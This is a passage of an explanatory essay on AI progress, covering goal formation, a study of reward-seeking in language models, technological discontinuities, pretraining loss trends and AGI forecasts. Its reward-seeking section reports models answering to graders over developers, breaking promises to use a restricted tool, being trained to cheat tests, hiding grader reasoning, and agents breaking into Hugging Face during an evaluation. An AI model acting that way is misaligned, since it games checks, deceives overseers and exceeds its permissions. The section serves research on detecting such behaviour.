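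This reply works for most jobs but is weaker for research, where finding the right question is often the hardest part. Mathematicians took many decades to build up their stock of famous unsolved problems, and AI solved several of them within months. If it keeps solving them faster than people can pose new ones, the supply of good questions will limit progress. Scientists also decide every day which odd results to follow up, and a supervisor who made all those decisions for an agent would be doing much of the research. The agents that attempted open-ended AI research did badly at this sort of judgement.

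A person could also take a middle course by setting a broad aim, such as finding out something important about prime numbers, and letting the system choose the question. The system would need good judgement about what is important, but no desires of its own. Developers might be able to train this judgement on mathematicians' rankings of questions. So general intelligence plausibly requires goal formation in the sense that a system must be able to recognise a good question to match the best scientists. It is much less plausible that the system must also want something nobody asked for.

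### How to detect an unintended aim

A system may not adopt the goal it is given. In one experiment, an RL agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Both aims led to the same behaviour throughout training, so they earned the same reward.

A language model can acquire a more general aim of this kind, called reward-seeking, in which it works out what will earn a high score and acts accordingly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward hacking, which is earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might notice that it could write a test's expected answers directly into its program, but decide against it only because a grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward without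 hacking it. It behaves as intended, but might not if it thought the grader was careless.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a way to detect the difference. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of an RL run that trained only its capabilities, with no safety training. One late copy was asked for a random odd number, but its input also contained a stray block of data in which a "grader" rewarded even numbers. It reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

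Such written reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on what it has learned about graders without writing it down. It may also recognise an obvious test. The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one programming style and OpenAI's users preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. In other versions, the company's leadership or a fictional European law replaced the users.

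Both sides of the conflict are necessary. A model that had learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing and adopt the style to please them. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to rise during the RL run. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

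*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an honesty test in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. A late copy of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. In each case the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late copy often went against what it had learned about its developer's wishes.

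To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known authority, and the method identified the right authority each time on short programming tasks. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Training the model to cheat in particular ways had apparently made it more responsive to graders in general.

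The study measured a stage of training, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and mostly covered programming. The trend also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, and did not find the trend. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL of the relevant kind, or something particular to OpenAI's training may have produced the trend.

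### The safety cost of broad training

The coin-seeking agent learned a habit that worked in one game. Reward-seeking could work in every environment that has a grader, which may be why varied training encourages it. Suppose a developer trains an agent for 1,000 rounds. If every round uses the same environment, a trick specific to that environment can earn reward 1,000 times, and training strengthens it each time. If each round uses a different environment, such a trick can earn reward only once, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all of them.

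*Physics of RL* describes a mathematical toy model of this effect. Even if a model rarely reasons about reward at the start, enough variety in training can make that reasoning dominant. Each time the starting rate drops tenfold, the variety needed grows by a roughly constant factor.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several RL set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If so, the variety that developers add to make models more generally capable would also favour reward seeking.

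Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests because it works out what earns a high score, so a good result no longer shows how it would behave when nobody was checking. They add that punishing bad behaviour may teach the model only that a particular grader penalizes that behaviour. Hidden reasoning about graders makes the problem harder to notice. In about 5% of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was reasoning about graders without mentioning grading.

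Meinke, who worked on both studies, thinks reward-seeking explains the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked the site during a cybersecurity evaluation, and METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Nobody had trained them to break into Hugging Face, so Meinke believes they were pursuing a general aim in a new situation. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on inferring motives from what the agents did and wrote.

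Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One possible remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so rewarding it no longer trains it to put the grader ahead of the developer. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, since models trained this way can still behave badly in new situations.

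## Would one missing capability cause a sudden jump?

Even if current AI lacks one of these four capabilities, supplying it might bring only gradual progress. The argument for a jump is that many jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose an agent finishes a job only if five abilities all work, and four of them work 90% of the time but the fifth only 10%. If failures are independent, the agent finishes 0.9⁴ × 0.1 of its jobs, or about 7%. If the fifth ability also worked 90% of the time, the agent would finish 59%. But that gain would be sudden only if the fifth ability improved all at once. If it improved by ten percentage points a year, the share of finished jobs would rise by less than seven points a year.

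### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If the record on a test has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system scores 20 points above the trend line, that is a ten-year jump. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

The size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. Suppose a record, measured every two years, rises from 10 to 20, 40, 80 and then 320. Another doubling would give 160, so on that trend the last result is one doubling, or two years, early. Extending a straight line from 10 through 80 would give about 103, and the extra 217 points equal nearly 19 years of progress at that line's rate.

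AI Impacts studied 38 trends from 21 cases in the history of technology. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and fifteen had one of at least a century, though some of these jumps depended on uncertain data. Grace (2020) counted ten events that clearly produced a jump of more than a century, and five more that clearly produced one of ten to a hundred years, in the project summary *Discontinuous progress in history*.

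Even those counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. It treats the frequency as a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumes that about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 4 in 50.

One of the largest jumps was in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. Ships had been getting faster so slowly that, at the earlier rate, it would have taken another 2,085 years to match the first telegraph cable, which was laid in 1858 and failed within weeks. AI has been improving quickly, so an advance has to be much larger to equal even ten years of progress at the earlier rate. None of the well-known successes in games and images was that large. AlexNet equaled three to six years of progress, the largest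 jump in chess equaled four, and AlphaGo perhaps a few. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to almost 100% in six months, but the benchmark was too new to have an earlier trend to compare this with.

### Where the gains came from

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that progress came mostly from small ideas. They trained small language models with the best public methods and the best public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given performance by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The text improved because it was collected more widely and filtered better, and the methods improved through many adjustments, such as new ways to represent word order. If a few large ideas had produced most of AI's progress instead, one more might matter a great deal.

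This result has two limits. The 2019 starting point, GPT-2, was already a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, so the comparison can't show how much that design contributed. The models were also tiny. Leading models use roughly a million times as much computation, and Patel and Han point out that much research on methods has gone into making such large training runs possible.

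*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) looks further back and finds that two changes mattered most for large models. The first was replacing the LSTM, which reads text one token after another, with the transformer, which compares all the tokens in the context directly. The second was a better rule for dividing computation between the size of a network and the amount of text it trains on. Developers had followed a 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which favoured very large networks. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a network four times its size that had used about the same amount of training computation, because Chinchilla had trained on much more text.

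Both changes save more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A method might cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. If the saving grows steadily between those sizes, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies it by about 1.3. A company that adopted the method early would see the benefit grow over several years as it built larger models. Much of the transformer's effect arrived gradually in this way, even though it was a single large idea.

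*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this as a formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is a model's capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. With A = 100 and T = 10, C is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better (A = 1,000) changes nothing until T grows. But if T is already 1,000, the same improvement immediately raises C from 100,000 to 1,000,000. So a new idea could cause a jump if it made better use of computers that companies already have. The paper also suggests that past ideas suited large training runs because researchers expected computation to keep growing and looked for methods that would benefit from it.

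Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that people often overestimate how much computation the company's models need. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). This suggests that better methods matter a lot, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a few ideas or many.

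### Reasoning models: a change of pace

Reinforcement learning on step-by-step reasoning is the closest recent example of adding a missing capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

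This was a large gain, but the overall trend became steeper without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. If the rate doubles, the best score rises as much in two years as it would have in four on the old trend, without any single model being responsible.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that several things changed within a few months, including how much computation models used to answer each question. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. It came from a test that gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late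 2025. That delay fits the idea that each company sped up when it learned to use the same method on a large scale. It also shows how the effect of one idea can be spread over time as companies adopt it at different points.

### The break in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent change appears in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Jakub Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce major results in mathematics. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means a probability of 47%.

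*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By November, OpenAI was therefore between four and five years ahead of its earlier trend. OpenAI made this gain over several models, and it is less than half of what AI Impacts would call a moderate jump.

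The break may not have required a new idea. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of ordinary research and a delayed increase in computation would then have arrived together. Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same data similarly in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the break could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss, but doubts that it is.

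Broader measures show no similar break, possibly because they also reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss leaves this out. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR published another possible explanation on 5 December, that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model can become much better at prediction without an equal gain in what it can do after reasoning at length.

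Conversely, a gradual improvement can produce a sudden ability. A system that gets each step of a 200-step proof right 98% of the time, and can't repair mistakes, will complete about 2% of such proofs. At 99.8% it will complete 67%. Someone who checks only finished proofs will see a sudden jump in mathematical ability, even though the system has become only slightly more reliable at each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of Pachocki's figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

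### Byrnes's case for a jump

Steven Byrnes, who doubts that a model with fixed weights can imitate a lifelong learner, argued in 2025 that a different kind of AI could arrive very suddenly. He thinks the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome's 750 or so megabytes, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and space rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple algorithm for general intelligence exists and that AI researchers haven't found it.

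Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. An AI with the brain's algorithm would instead learn a new job much as a person does, so companies would not have to build training for each skill. He guesses that it could run, and even learn everything from scratch, on a single gaming graphics card. Existing data centres could then run enormous numbers of copies as soon as somebody discovered the algorithm. This is the case in which T is already large and a better A brings gains at once.

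Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that somebody could have made years earlier. But it does happen, and one of his examples is the wheeled suitcase.

Several readers replied that incomplete versions of the brain's algorithm would come before a complete one. They expected developers to combine an early version with language models, which already contain a great deal of knowledge, and moderately improve on existing systems. Progress might then speed up without a sudden jump. The history of AI supports this view. Convolutional networks were recognizing handwritten digits more than a decade before AlexNet, and reinforcement learning produced reasoning models by building on what language models had learned from text.

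Another reader pointed out that several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer but none is much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. This is weaker evidence against Byrnes because researchers generally train all these designs to predict text. The designs may therefore share a limit that comes from the training and would not apply to a brain-like system.

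The reply about incomplete versions would fail if a partial version did almost nothing. Nuclear chain reactions, another of Byrnes's examples, behave like this. If each splitting atom causes 0.9 others to split on average, the reaction dies out, but if it causes 1.1, the reaction grows about 14,000-fold in 100 generations. Learning could have a similar threshold if each new concept made further concepts sufficiently easier to learn. But a system above the threshold should show this acceleration in a small subject before it masters everything. A program that learned chess endgames or knot theory from very few examples, and kept learning faster, would be good reason to take Byrnes's scenario more seriously.

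### How soon another large advance might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander responds to people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a new approach. He dates the transformer to 2017 and modern deep learning to 2010, which makes them nine and sixteen years old. He estimates a 25% chance of another advance as big as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as big as deep learning within five.

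Alexander relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. His figures follow if today is a random moment in the wait between one advance and the next. Suppose T years of the wait have passed. For the next advance to come within t years, at least a fraction T/(T + t) of the wait must already be over. The chance of that is

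P = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t).

P is 25% when t = T/3, which is three years for T = 9 and just over five for T = 16, and 50% when t = T. With T = 9, there is a 10% chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years.

The short-term figure doesn't depend much on this rule. If advances came at random with an average gap of nine years, the chance of one within three years would be 1 − e^(−3/9), or 28%. The choice of which advances to count matters far more. Alexander's list also includes the multi-layer network of 1967. Deep learning came 43 years after that and the transformer 7 years later, an average gap of 25 years, which lowers the chance within three years to 11%. But if the reasoning models of 2024 were as important as the transformer, T is only 2, which gives a 25% chance of another such advance within eight months.

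The next large advance also might not supply the capability that AI still needs to reach AGI. It might make models cheaper to run instead. If only half of large advances would supply that capability, the 25% falls to about 12%.

Alexander considers two other objections. The first is that ideas may get harder to find. He replies that fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. AI research has grown unusually fast, and AI can increasingly help with it. The second objection is that a new idea may take years to become useful. The transformer, for example, came five years before ChatGPT. He replies that most of that time went into building larger systems, which companies now have. This reply is only partly convincing, because ChatGPT also needed training on human feedback. *No Silver Bullets* reports that its contest team needed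 a lot of engineering even to restore memory between moves.

Alexander doesn't expect a jump. He thinks companies will stay with language models as long as larger ones keep improving, then try other approaches until one works and keep progressing at about the same rate. That would fit the large companies, but laboratories such as AMI Labs and Oak Lab are already pursuing other designs, and one of them could succeed while language models are still improving.

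### What researchers expect

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey on the future of the field in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. The wording leaves open whether reinforcement learning on reasoning, then new, counts as a current approach. Respondents could also have given this answer whether they thought AGI needed several small improvements or one great discovery. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

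Forecasts from people who study AI progress full-time are more specific and much less uniform. In February 2026, a simple model by Thomas Kwa, listed among METR's *Notes*, predicted that AI would do 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Its authors all now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably exist in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give AI a 35% to 65% chance of surpassing top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Because they are a small group who work together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

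Such a forecast doesn't require anyone to discover a missing capability. If AI improves the algorithms that make AI, each improvement could speed up the next, until years of progress took months. Davidson describes the condition for this with r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed supply of chips.

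Ideas that work best at large scale make r hard to measure. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company's new algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 3.3 in this year's larger training run, but by only 2.5 at last year's size. The rest of the saving came from added computation, which would not be available if the supply of chips were fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is probably small. In this example it would lower r by about a quarter, which matters if r is close to 1. He wants AI companies to publish how their newest algorithms perform with the previous year's computation, so that outsiders can work out the real figure.
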